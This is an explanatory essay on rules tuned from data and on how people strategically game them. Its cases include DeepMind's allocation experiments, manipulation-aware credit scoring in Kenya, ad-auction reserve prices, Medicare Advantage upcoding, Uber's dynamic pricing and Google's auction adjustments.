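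The choice of rival rules also affects what a vote can show. *HCMD-zero* (2022) describes a successor method that needs no rivals designed by researchers. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the same researchers, reports that the method starts with a random rule. People play two games under that rule and vote for the one they preferred, and the votes train the next version. After about seven cycles with new players, the rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Doing without researcher-designed rivals removes one source of researchers' bias, but votes are still the only objective.

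### A pool that players have to refill

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues replaced votes with money and added a resource that can run out. A pool starts with 200 units, and in each round an allocator divides some or all of it among four players. Players keep part of what they receive and return the rest, which grows by 40% and goes back into the pool. The pool can't exceed 200 units, and it can't recover once it is empty.

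If the allocator hands out everything, the pool stays full as long as players keep no more than about 29% of what they receive, because 71% × 1.4 is roughly 100%. If everyone keeps half, the pool shrinks by 30% a round and falls below 1 unit within 15 rounds.

The researchers trained a reinforcement-learning agent on simulated players that imitated people, to maximise the total that players kept over 40 rounds. They then tested it on people against three simple rules, with 40 groups each. The equal rule ignored past behaviour, the proportional rule divided the pool in proportion to what each player returned in the last round, and the mixed rule averaged the two.

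| Allocation rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | 65% | 55% |

(The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the last figure is a share of all 40 games or only of those that lasted, but only the first reading gives a whole number of games.)

The learned allocator kept the pool going longer than the equal and mixed rules did, but not significantly longer than the proportional rule. Its advantage over the proportional rule was that more players shared the pool. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing once received nothing from then on, and often only one player was left to keep the pool going. The researchers reported that players kept about 150% more in total under the learned allocator than under the proportional rule, with much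 less inequality.

The agent had learned to be generous when the pool was full and strict when it was low. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer that drew them back in. An outcome that isn't in the objective can still improve if it helps with what the objective measures. Equality wasn't part of the agent's objective, but more people kept contributing when more were included.

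The evidence about the long run is weaker because it comes from simulated players. Simulated games lasted an average of 271 rounds under the agent, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule, with very wide variation. The people in this experiment played only 40 rounds, so their games can't show whether the agent sustains a pool for hundreds of rounds.

### A readable copy of the learned rule

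Koster and colleagues then tried to capture the agent's behaviour in a formula. Their rule divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned:

w = (R ÷ 200)^22

R is the size of the pool. They chose the exponent 22 because it gave simulated players the highest total earnings. The high exponent makes the rule nearly proportional until the pool is almost full, as the offers to a player who returned nothing in the last round show:

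| Pool size | Fraction divided equally | Offer to that player |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

Players can return only whole units, so an offer of 0.07 gives them no chance to contribute again. If the rule delays its offer until the pool has recovered, it can give them enough to start contributing again.

In a new experiment with 40 groups per rule, the formula and the agent produced similar total earnings, and both did better than the proportional rule. The formula also produced less inequality than the agent. The researchers then trained a second agent on many more games and compared it with the formula, using 80 groups for each. Players earned somewhat more in total under this agent, but their earnings were less equal.

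Players nevertheless preferred the formula. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but gave only the agent's goal, not how it worked. Still, an operator who looked only at total earnings would have chosen the agent over the formula that players preferred.

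The imitated players had also predicted how real people would behave under the formula, although their training data included no games played under it. This partly answers the Lucas critique, at least for a new rule in the same game with similar players. It doesn't guarantee good predictions when people have had months to study a rule. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitation can also miss sudden shifts in a group's behaviour, such as when so many people have telephones that everyone else wants one.

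### Players who know that a system learns from them

The *Deep mechanism design* review notes that people may try to influence a rule if they know their behaviour will train it. The DeepMind experiments gave players little reason to do so. The researchers froze each network before testing it, and in the voting study they tried to stop people from taking part twice. A player who gave up earnings to teach the next version to be more generous would probably never have played under that version.

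Players could still have learned to exploit a frozen rule. In the shared-pool game, someone could keep all of a generous offer from the agent, then sit out the exclusion that followed and wait for another offer. Koster and colleagues tested the effect of experience by having groups play three games in a row, averaging about 27 rounds each. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the second agent and fell under the proportional rule, even though players under the proportional rule were told how to keep the pool full. If some players did learn to exploit the agent, the harm didn't outweigh the gains from cooperation over the three games.

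People change their behaviour to influence a system that learns from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), an online laboratory experiment with a music recommender, researchers gave groups of participants different information about how the algorithm worked and whether it would personalise their recommendations, and the groups behaved significantly differently. In a survey afterwards, some participants said they helped the algorithms on their own music platforms learn their tastes, while others said they hid information from them. The experiment can't show how far people would go in an auction, because a bidder gains by misleading the seller, whereas listeners and a recommender both benefit from better recommendations.

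Manipulation also takes skill. In *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms*, Hagenbach and Salas (2025) asked people to choose what to reveal to an algorithm trained to guess their characteristics. Information about how the algorithm worked helped them see correlations they otherwise missed. A published tuning rule might help manipulators in the same way.

People may also react to what they believe about a system, whether or not it is true. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they think it values analytical traits. A tuner could therefore receive distorted data even if participants misunderstand it.

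### Small stakes and short games

The voting study paid at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and the shared-pool study paid about £15 an hour. These payments are large enough to make people think about their choices, but too small to make them hire an analyst or write a program to test the rule for weaknesses. The shared-pool study also excluded the roughly 10% of games in which someone dropped out. If players were more likely to leave when a rule gave them nothing, the remaining games make such rules look better than they were.

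All the players in both DeepMind studies came from Britain and the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States in two short economic games. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with other people, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

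The time players have to learn how an agent behaves matters more for manipulation than their nationality does. Even those who encountered the second agent three times had only about 80 rounds, and they had far less to gain from exploiting it than a large advertising buyer or lender would.

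## Field experiments: reserve prices and cash rewards set from data

Field experiments change the rules that people face in their daily lives or business, so participants can use the skills and contacts they already have. An experiment in Nairobi paid people to game a learned formula, and one at Yahoo tested whether reserve prices computed from data would earn more from advertisers.

### Paying people whose phones look rich

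Some Kenyan lenders use apps that record how people use their phones and compute a credit score from that data. When the experiment took place, about 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan. Borrowers who find out which habits raise their credit limit have a reason to adopt them.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, built an app that imitated these lenders. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so their app paid cash to people whose phone use resembled that of a target group, such as people with high incomes. They worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi to sign up 1,557 adults, who agreed to keep the app on their phones for about 16 weeks. The app recorded data including when people called and texted, which apps they used and where they went. A survey at enrolment recorded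 each person's actual income and score on a reasoning test.

Each Wednesday, participants could accept a new challenge that ran until the following Tuesday. There were three kinds:

- In control weeks, everyone received the same payment, whatever they did with their phones. These weeks showed how people naturally behaved.
- A simple challenge paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, for example 12 shillings per incoming call, up to 250 shillings.
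- A complex challenge paid up to 1,000 shillings, or roughly $10, if the app classified the participant as a high earner, say, or as intelligent.

### Putting a price on faking

Björkegren and colleagues used the simple challenges to measure how hard each behaviour was to fake. They assumed that moving a behaviour *a* units from its natural level costs a person ½*ca*². Someone paid *b* per unit then does best by choosing *a* = *b*/*c*, so dividing the rate of pay by the average response gives *c*.

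For each extra cent per text, participants sent about 24.5 more texts a week, which implies a *c* of about 0.04. The researchers' full estimate, which allows for differences between people, was 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls. At those values, ten extra texts cost a typical person 1.75 cents in money and trouble, and ten extra calls cost 24 cents. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

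Ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit natural behaviour. The manipulation-aware method, like Hennessy and Goodhart's, fits them to the behaviour they would provoke. With one feature, it minimises the average of

[y − α − β(x + β/c)]²

where y is the payment the operator would ideally make, x is the person's natural behaviour, α is a constant, β is the weight and c varies between people. β appears twice because a higher weight makes the feature count for more and also makes people fake it more.

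Suppose an operator wants to score people by 3x1 + 2x2, where x1 and x2 are unrelated features, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first is the better predictor, but half the people can easily fake it, and faking *a* units takes *a*²/4 in effort. If the operator gives it a weight of w, they add 2w units, which raises their scores by 2w². The other half never fake it. Nobody fakes the second feature because doing so takes too much effort, so it keeps its weight of 2.

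The operator can correct the average by subtracting w² from every score, but this leaves the fakers' scores w² too high and everyone else's w² too low. The mean squared error is (3 − w)² + w⁴.

| Weight on the cheap feature | Error if nobody fakes | Error with faking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 17 |
| 3 | 0 | 81 |

The best weight on the stronger feature is 1, half the weight on the weaker one. If everyone could fake equally well, subtracting a constant would remove the error and the weight could stay at 3, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's example. The weight has to fall because people differ in how well they can fake, so the operator can't tell a genuinely high value from a faked one. These differences can also raise the weight if the people an operator wants to reward find faking easier than others do, because faking is then evidence that they belong to the target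 group.

In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 on natural behaviour and 3,961 once people responded to the rule. The manipulation-aware rule had an error of 9.16 on natural behaviour and 1.94 once people responded. An operator comparing the two on historical records would therefore wrongly pick ordinary regression. Retraining it on the latest data each round didn't help, because the new rules kept switching between high and low weights on the easiest feature to fake. After a thousand rounds, the error was still swinging between about 565 and 11,600.

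That failure came largely from discarding old data. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, the simulated operator kept the records from every round, and the error fell to 8.4 after two retrainings and 1.96 after a thousand. All these simulations also used the model of behaviour that the method assumes. When the researchers gave the method double the true costs and left out links between behaviours, its error when people faked their behaviour rose from 1.94 to 10.83.

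### What happened when participants knew the formula

For the income target, the standard rule added 0.625 cents per outgoing call and 0.065 cents per incoming text, and subtracted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. The manipulation-aware rule cut the penalty on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters, to 0.107 cents, but cut the reward for outgoing calls by only 13%. It dropped the reward for incoming texts and added a small penalty for evening texts.

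Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of the rules. They told some people only the target and gave others the formula and a calculator to work out their earnings. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical gap between what people received under a rule and what they should have received. A participant-week is one person taking part for one week.

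| Target | Formula | Standard rule | Manipulation-aware rule | Participant-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Hidden | $3.549 | $3.525 | 75 and 75 |
| Income | Shown | $3.675 | $3.484 | 90 and 74 |
| Income and intelligence, averaged | Hidden | $4.224 | $4.216 | 156 and 156 |
| Income and intelligence, averaged | Shown | $4.356 | $4.189 | 166 and 154 |

When the formula was hidden, the two rules did about equally well. When it was shown, the manipulation-aware rule's error was 5% lower for income and 4% lower for the two targets together. Across all the study's targets, its advantage was 12% with the formula shown and 1% with it hidden.

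The income result is weak on its own. The $0.19 gap is about as large as the standard errors of the two figures ($0.18 and $0.24). Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even without faking, a formula would reduce the typical error by only about 1.3% compared with paying everyone the same. A 5% gap between two such formulas means that faking made the standard rule worse than a flat payment, or that chance widened the gap. Chance probably played some part, because the manipulation-aware rule did slightly better when people knew how to game it. The evidence for intelligence is stronger, because the $0.14 gap is about twice its standard error, assuming the two groups are independent.

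A later revision, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), provides stronger evidence. It estimates that revealing the formula worsened the standard rule's performance by 23% and the manipulation-aware rule's by 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The 2023 version estimated losses of 17% and 6%.

Participants who saw the standard income formula made about 14 more calls a week and sent about 17 fewer texts. The formula rewarded both changes, although the estimates were imprecise. Those who knew only the target tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, but these changes could easily be due to chance. Secrecy may therefore have protected the standard rule for a week, among people who had little opportunity to test their guesses.

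Accuracy is also only part of what matters, since participants spend time and money on faking. Björkegren and colleagues calculated that if the operator counted this time and money in full, the reward per call in the income formula would fall from 0.50 to 0.18 cents, while the predicted error would rise only from $3.586 to $3.607. The operator could thus spare people most of the pointless effort and lose very little accuracy.

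Measuring these costs takes months of expensive experiments, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and Busara staff, to guess how participants would respond. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulation, using them still removed most of the extra error that faking caused in the income formula, but made little difference for intelligence. An operator with no experimental data could start from such guesses.

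### Reserve prices at Yahoo

The main evidence that tuning from data can work in a real market comes from Yahoo's search-advertising auctions. The economists Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz estimated how much advertisers valued clicks and used auction theory to calculate reserve prices from the estimates. They tested the new reserves in a large randomised experiment, and revenue rose substantially, as the theory had predicted.

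A search page has several advertising positions, so a reserve price can affect what more than one advertiser pays. Suppose there are only two advertisers, and the top position brings 100 clicks a day and the lower one 60. The lower advertiser values a click at $2 and pays the reserve r for each of its 60 clicks. In the standard model of these auctions, the top advertiser must pay enough that the lower one wouldn't prefer the top position. That amount is 40 × $2 + 60r a day, which is the value to the lower advertiser of 40 more clicks plus what it already pays. Raising r from $0.10 to $0.50 increases the lower advertiser's daily bill from $6 to $30 and the top advertiser's from $86 to $110.

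A reserve price adds less revenue when more bidders compete. The next table shows average revenue from a second-price auction for one item, with bidders' values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best reserve is 0.5 however many bidders there are.

| Bidders | No reserve | Reserve of 0.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | n/a |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.8% |
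| 10 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.01% |

In theory, most of the gain from better reserves should come from keywords with few bidders. Each advertiser in those auctions also supplies a large share of the data used to set the reserve, so advertisers can manipulate the reserve most easily where tuning it is most profitable.

*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a field experiment with banner ads on web pages, in which reserve prices raised a major publisher's revenue by 35% compared with no reserve. This comparison is a weak test of a learned reserve, because even a rough guess can capture much of the benefit. In the example above with two bidders, a reserve of 0.3 gives about 65% of the gain from the best reserve.

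Both experiments measured the seller's revenue. Some of that revenue came from advertisers who paid more for the same clicks or views, so higher revenue shows that tuning served the seller's goal, but not that the market as a whole worked better.

### When separate tests mislead

The display experiment also found evidence that advertisers need to buy a minimum number of views. If a reserve shuts such an advertiser out of some auctions, the advertiser has to bid more in others, including those the experimenters left unchanged for comparison. The difference between the two groups of auctions no longer shows what would happen if the publisher used reserves everywhere.

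Personalised reserves can cause problems even when no one changes their bids. Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices*, compare two ways of applying them. Under a "lazy" reserve, the auction picks the highest bidder and then checks whether that bidder meets their own reserve. Under an "eager" reserve, it first removes every bidder who doesn't meet their reserve and then picks the highest of the rest. Eager reserves lead to higher welfare, but simple randomised tests of them produce wrong results.

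A small example shows one way this can happen. Bidders A and B each independently bid 8 or 10 with equal probability, and the auction breaks ties at random.

| A's reserve | B's reserve | Average revenue, eager | Average revenue, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

With eager reserves, a test on either A or B alone shows a gain of 0.5. A tuner that adopts both changes loses 1, because each bidder was the fallback when the other failed to meet its reserve. With lazy reserves, each test shows a loss of 0.5, and the two losses add up to the true loss of 1.

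### Too little time to change the next update

The Kenyan participants had good reason to game the current week's formula but almost none to influence later ones. The researchers fitted the formulas to data from the earlier control and simple weeks, and one person could hardly have changed a formula based on more than a thousand people. The researchers also didn't retrain the formulas on people's responses to them, so the experiment tested manipulation of a fixed rule.

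Björkegren and colleagues tried to make up for the short time people had to learn. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, they held focus groups to find the most effective ways of changing each behaviour, then discussed such methods with every participant at enrolment. But they also limited how much participants could learn from one another, partly by randomly changing the targets and rules each person faced. Only 3% of participants' phone communication was with other people in the study.

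People trying to game a real lender's algorithm can work more patiently. The researchers cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Two years of data from ordinary borrowers might never have shown how little it would take to do that.

Björkegren and colleagues used their measured costs to simulate repeated retraining. The standard rule nearly caught up with the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds in which people adapted and the operator retrained. It then got worse, so an experiment that stopped after four rounds would have made retraining look like a solution. For intelligence, the standard rule eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

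Advertisers have more money at stake and more time, since they may bid in the same auctions for years. A seller uses those bids to estimate their values. The Yahoo result shows that the seller was better off after advertisers responded to one calculated set of reserves. It doesn't show what advertisers would do once they understood that lower bids could lower the next set. In the earlier example with one buyer, halved bids cost the seller half its revenue even after the reserve was recalculated and fell. A test that ended before that recalculation could not have measured this lasting loss.

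A small trial can hide the problem even if it runs for a long time. Suppose an advertiser would have to give up $1,000 of profit to bring down future reserves, and the lower reserves would save it $5,000 if they applied to every auction. If the seller uses learned reserves in only 5% of auctions, and the advertiser can't tell which ones, it would still have to give up $1,000 but would save only $250. So it bids honestly during the trial and starts shading its bids after the full launch.

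To test for this directly, a seller could set reserves for half its advertisers from their own past bids and for the other half from the bids of similar advertisers, and tell each group how its reserves are set. Lower bids in the first group, at comparable reserves, would be a sign of manipulation. The two groups should bid in separate auctions so that one doesn't affect the other's results. The test also needs to last through several reserve updates, because the first reserves would come from bids that advertisers made before they knew the rule.

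## Deployed systems: Medicare payments, ride-hailing pay and search advertising

A published formula helps set what the US government pays health insurers for each person who chooses a private plan under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. American insurers have studied this formula for more than twenty years, with billions of dollars at stake.

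### How a regression pays an insurer

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it instead pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount per member to cover their care. Medicare Advantage has about 34.9 million members, more than half of those eligible, and the average payment for 2026 is $16,242 per member, according to HME News' *MedPAC report recommends increased pay for physicians, increased oversight of Medicare Advantage*.

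If every member brought in the same payment, insurers would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, therefore pays more for members it expects to cost more. It fits a regression to records from traditional Medicare, which relates people's spending in one year to their age, sex and diagnoses from the year before. Each coefficient becomes a number of points, and a member's points add up to a risk score. For 2027, the payment works out roughly as

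monthly payment = base rate × (points ÷ 1.079) × (1 − 0.059)

The divisor comes from CMS's *CY 2027 Rate Announcement* and keeps the average score in traditional Medicare close to 1 as recorded diagnoses change. CMS applies the 5.9% cut because private plans report more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does for similar people.

If the base rate is $1,000 a month and a member has 1.30 points, the insurer receives about $1,134 a month. One more diagnosis worth 0.2 points adds $174 a month, or about $2,100 a year, whether or not the member needs any more care.

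The payment is meant to equal what the member's care would cost, and the risk score is a proxy for that cost. Insurers can profit by enrolling people who cost less than their scores predict, or by raising the scores of people they already cover.

### Cheap patients with expensive diagnoses

Until 2004, Medicare adjusted its payments to private plans mainly for factors such as age, sex and place of residence. In *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014) studied what changed when Medicare added diagnoses to the formula. They argued that paying more for sicker people could give insurers more room to pick profitable patients, because medical costs vary more among people with high predicted costs.

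An example with four patients shows the effect. The formula is right on average for both the healthy pair and the sick pair. A flat payment equal to the average cost of all four would be $11,500.

| Patient | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Insurer's gain, flat payment | Insurer's gain, adjusted payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $2,000 | $9,500 | $1,000 |
| B | $3,000 | $4,000 | $7,500 | −$1,000 |
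| C | $20,000 | $10,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| D | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$18,500 | −$10,000 |

An insurer with room for one more member would choose patient A under the flat payment and patient C under the adjusted one, and would earn slightly more under the adjusted payment. But an insurer that could enrol every profitable patient would make $18,500 under the flat payment and $11,000 under the adjusted one. Whether risk adjustment saves the government money therefore depends on how precisely insurers can select patients.

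Brown and colleagues could not observe what members cost their private insurers, so they compared what people had cost traditional Medicare before moving to a private plan with the costs of people who stayed. They did this for the years before and after the 2004 change. After the change, people who joined private plans had higher risk scores than earlier joiners but lower costs than those scores predicted.

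In an earlier working paper, Brown and colleagues estimated that the government's extra payments for private-plan members rose after risk adjustment began and totalled $30 billion in 2006, nearly 8% of all Medicare spending. Congress also raised payments to private plans at about the same time, so this total is weaker evidence about the formula than the pattern of selection is.

Selection can also distort the regression, because CMS fits it only to people who remain in traditional Medicare. Take 100 people with the same risk score, half of whom cost $8,000 a year and half $12,000. A regression on all of them predicts $10,000. If 40 of the lower-cost people join private plans, the average cost of the 60 who stay is $11,333. Refitting the formula on the new data would then raise the prediction for everyone with that score to $11,333, and the overpayment for each lower-cost member of a private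 plan would rise from $2,000 to $3,333.

### More diagnoses for the same people

An insurer that wants higher scores can encourage its doctors to record more diagnoses. This is hard to measure because a private plan's high scores could mean more thorough coding or sicker members. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by studying the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever kind of cover they had.

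When people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the county's population stays the same, so its average risk score would not change if both kinds of coverage recorded diagnoses alike, even if only the healthiest people moved. If private plans record more diagnoses, the average rises as their share of the population grows. The table assumes a true average score of 1.00.

| Share of county in private plans | Average score, same coding | Average score, private plans code 10% higher |
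|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Geruso and Layton compared counties where private enrolment grew at different speeds and found that private plans gave their members risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. This estimate would be too high if private plans happened to grow fastest where people were becoming sicker, but the payment rules provide a check. A new member's first score comes from diagnoses recorded before joining, so extra coding should raise the county average a year after enrolment grows, which is when the increase appeared.

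The gap was wider for insurers more closely integrated with their doctors. UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), a university press release about the research, reports that inflation was highest among physician-owned insurers. This makes sense because the insurer gets the extra payment but a doctor has to record the diagnosis, and an insurer has more influence over doctors who share its profits.

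A higher score does not prove fraud, because some of the extra diagnoses in private plans are probably correct. Diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors in traditional Medicare, so doctors there have little reason to record every condition. But the regression estimates the cost of each diagnosis from those doctors' patients. If private plans also record milder cases, their average patient with a given diagnosis costs less than the plan is paid, even when every diagnosis is correct.

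The uniform 5.9% cut cannot fix this for every insurer. One that inflates its scores by 6% is paid almost exactly the right amount, since 1.06 × 0.941 is about 0.997. One that inflates them by 16% is still paid 9% too much, while one that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does loses 5.9%, so the cut penalises insurers that don't inflate their scores. Björkegren and colleagues faced the same difficulty in Kenya, where subtracting a constant could not correct for differences in how easily people could fake.

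In the press release, Michael Geruso recommended a remedy close to theirs, which was for the payment formula to put less weight on the conditions that are easiest to manipulate.

### A formula that officials revise

CMS did something like this in a new version of the formula, which it phased in from 2024 and fully adopted in 2026. The new version removed some diagnoses from the payment calculation. It also gave diabetes the same weight with or without recorded complications, so an insurer can no longer raise its payment by moving a patient from one diabetes category to another.

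The overpayments persisted. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, tracks them each year. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that the government will spend about $76 billion (14%) more on private-plan members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare.

Most of that now comes from selection. In a press release, MedPAC (2026) put the effect of selection at roughly 11%, which leaves about 3 percentage points for coding and everything else. If coding accounted for all 3 points, scores before the 5.9% cut would be about 9% too high, which is within Geruso and Layton's range.

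The size of the coding effect is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for private plans, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that put the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%. The Alliance has an interest in a low figure, but CMS runs the programme, so two official bodies, CMS and MedPAC, also disagree. MedPAC acknowledges that it often cannot separate all the causes of selection and coding with the available data. Some selection may involve no strategy by insurers, for example if people who expect to need little care are more willing to accept a plan's limited choice of doctors.

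CMS has since closed one route to extra payments. From 2027, it will generally ignore diagnoses that insurers add from reviews of medical charts without linking them to a recorded visit. In its final decisions for that year, CMS (2026) estimated that this would lower payments by 1.53% on average. In January, CMS (2026) had forecast that the underlying trend in coding would raise risk scores by 2.45% that year.

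The agency had also proposed refitting the regression to newer data, but dropped the idea. Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* reports that the agency will keep using a model built on diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019. This decision and other adjustments raised the average increase from the proposed 0.09% to a final 2.48%. The agency received nearly 47,000 comments between the two announcements, and Patil and Schmidt note that final rates are often higher than proposed ones. Anyone can lobby the people who decide when to retrain a reinforcement-learning agent in the same way, even though they can't lobby the agent itself.

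Medicare's tuner is therefore a fitted formula that officials revise every few years, not a program that updates itself. It is still the best-measured case of tuning in a real market, because CMS publishes the formula, the 2004 change has a clear date, and traditional Medicare provides a large comparison group whose doctors mostly gain nothing from recording extra diagnoses. Researchers rarely have any of these advantages when a company sets the numbers.

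### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pricing

When Uber started in Britain, passengers paid according to the distance and duration of the trip, and the company took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and other parts of the country followed by that summer. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, from the locations, the time, the probability that someone will cancel and other factors it does not disclose. Uber must estimate the probability of cancellation somehow, but it has not said what its system is designed to maximise.

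Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the change from outside in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. Data protection law gives British drivers the right to a copy of the data a company keeps about them. 
In total, 258 drivers shared records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

Hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. The figures below are adjusted for inflation but leave out drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. The last row divides the second row by the first to estimate roughly what share of their time drivers spent on jobs.

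| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Hourly pay, with waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Share of working time on jobs | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits, not lower pay per job. Waits may have grown because higher fares under the new pricing put passengers off, or because Uber signed up more drivers, as drivers in the study suspected. Uber doesn't pay drivers for waiting time, so it can put more of them on the road and offer passengers quicker pick-ups at almost no cost.

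Averages across all drivers also change when people join or leave. Among the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The average for all 114 fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07 per hour. Binns and colleagues call this a larger fall than in the full sample, but by their own figures it is smaller, unless they didn't adjust these two averages for inflation.

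### The same average share, a larger cut

Before the study came out, Uber responded to press reports that its cut could reach 47%. A spokesman said that such shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week", and that the company's share had been stable for many years. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's share still averaged 25% across trips after dynamic pricing. But its median share was 29%, it took more than half of some fares, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

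Even so, the average percentage can stay the same while the company takes more money. The data show that Uber took larger shares of expensive fares, as in this example with two trips:

| | Fare | Uber's share | Uber's cut | Driver's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | £10 | 10% | £1 | £9 |
| Long trip | £40 | 40% | £16 | £24 |
| Both trips | £50 | 25% on average | £17 | £33 |

At a flat 25%, Uber would have taken £12.50 of the £50. Its average share across the two trips is still 25%, but it takes 36% more money, so a regulator who monitored only the average percentage would miss the increase.

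Binns and colleagues report that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This figure is less certain than the spread of shares across trips. The £8.47 average covers January 2020 to February 2022, when the pandemic disrupted travel, and the researchers describe no adjustment for inflation, although prices in Britain rose sharply afterwards. They also have no usable fare data for the year before dynamic pricing, because Uber's records changed, so part of the increase might have happened before the new system began.

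Their evidence that pay became unpredictable is even weaker. They trained regressions to predict pay from over 60 details of each trip, such as distance and time of day, and tested one year's model on the next year's trips. A model trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 data, with an R² of −54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The researchers conclude that drivers' experience from earlier years had lost much of its value.

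But a model trained on data from 2019, long before dynamic pricing, predicted 2024 pay with an R² of 0.83, nearly as well as a model trained on 2023 data, so the old patterns cannot have disappeared. A regression with so many inputs can make large errors when one of them changes its meaning or range. This may explain the 2023 result better than a sudden loss of pattern in drivers' pay.

The sample is also small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers who signed up with a campaigning organisation may have had more complaints than most. They are similar in age and sex to drivers in general, though somewhat younger, but this doesn't show that their pay was typical.

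### Google's adjustments to its ad auctions

Outsiders had to infer what Uber was doing from its payments, but a court could read Google's internal documents and question its employees under oath. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search and in the text ads that appear next to search results. His findings describe at length how the company adjusted its auctions to raise prices.

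Google ranks ads by what advertisers bid and by how likely people are to click, among other things. One adjustment that witnesses discussed at the trial, known as squashing, reduces the influence of differences in predicted clicks. In a simplified auction of this kind, the winner pays just enough per click to keep its place:

price = runner-up's bid × (runner-up's click rate ÷ winner's click rate)^s

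With s = 1, click rates have their full effect, and a lower s shrinks the differences between them. This exponent is a textbook version, not Google's own formula. Suppose the runner-up bids $4 and people click on its ad half as often as on the winner's.

| s | Winner's price per click |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | $2.00 |
| 0.9 | $2.14 |
| 0.8 | $2.30 |
| 0.5 | $2.83 |

The price goes up even though the winner's bid and the ads stay the same. An operator can present such a change as giving weaker ads a fairer chance, which may be partly true.

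Mehta summarised his findings in a second opinion, on remedies, *United States of America v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Google had raised prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks", without fear of losing advertisers. It kept the increases small so that advertisers would mistake them for the ordinary price fluctuations of an auction.

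People at Google made these decisions by testing changes in experiments and choosing which ones to launch. Jerry Dischler, who had run the company's ads business, testified that only a fraction of the experiments led to a launch.

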